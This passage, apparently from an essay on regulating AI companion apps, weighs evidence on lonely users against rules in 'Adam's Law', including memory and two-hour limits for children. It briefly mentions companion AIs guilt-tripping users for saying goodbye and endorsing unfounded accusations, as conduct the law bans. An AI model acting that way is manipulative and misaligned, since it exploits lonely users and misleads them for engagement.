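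The relief may not last. In the British trial, people felt slightly better after each conversation with a warm AI but showed no measurable benefit after a month. Each conversation may help for an evening without changing the underlying isolation, which would explain both results. Neither study focused on severely isolated people, who might benefit or be harmed more than the average participant.

The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. Banning an AI from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye would leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. An AI that couldn't endorse unfounded accusations could still say "that sounds frightening". But Adam's Law also turns off a companion's long-term memory for children by default and limits children to two hours a day. Unless a parent changes the settings, a lonely 15-year-old will have to explain their troubles again each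 evening, and nobody has measured whether this protects them more than it hurts them.
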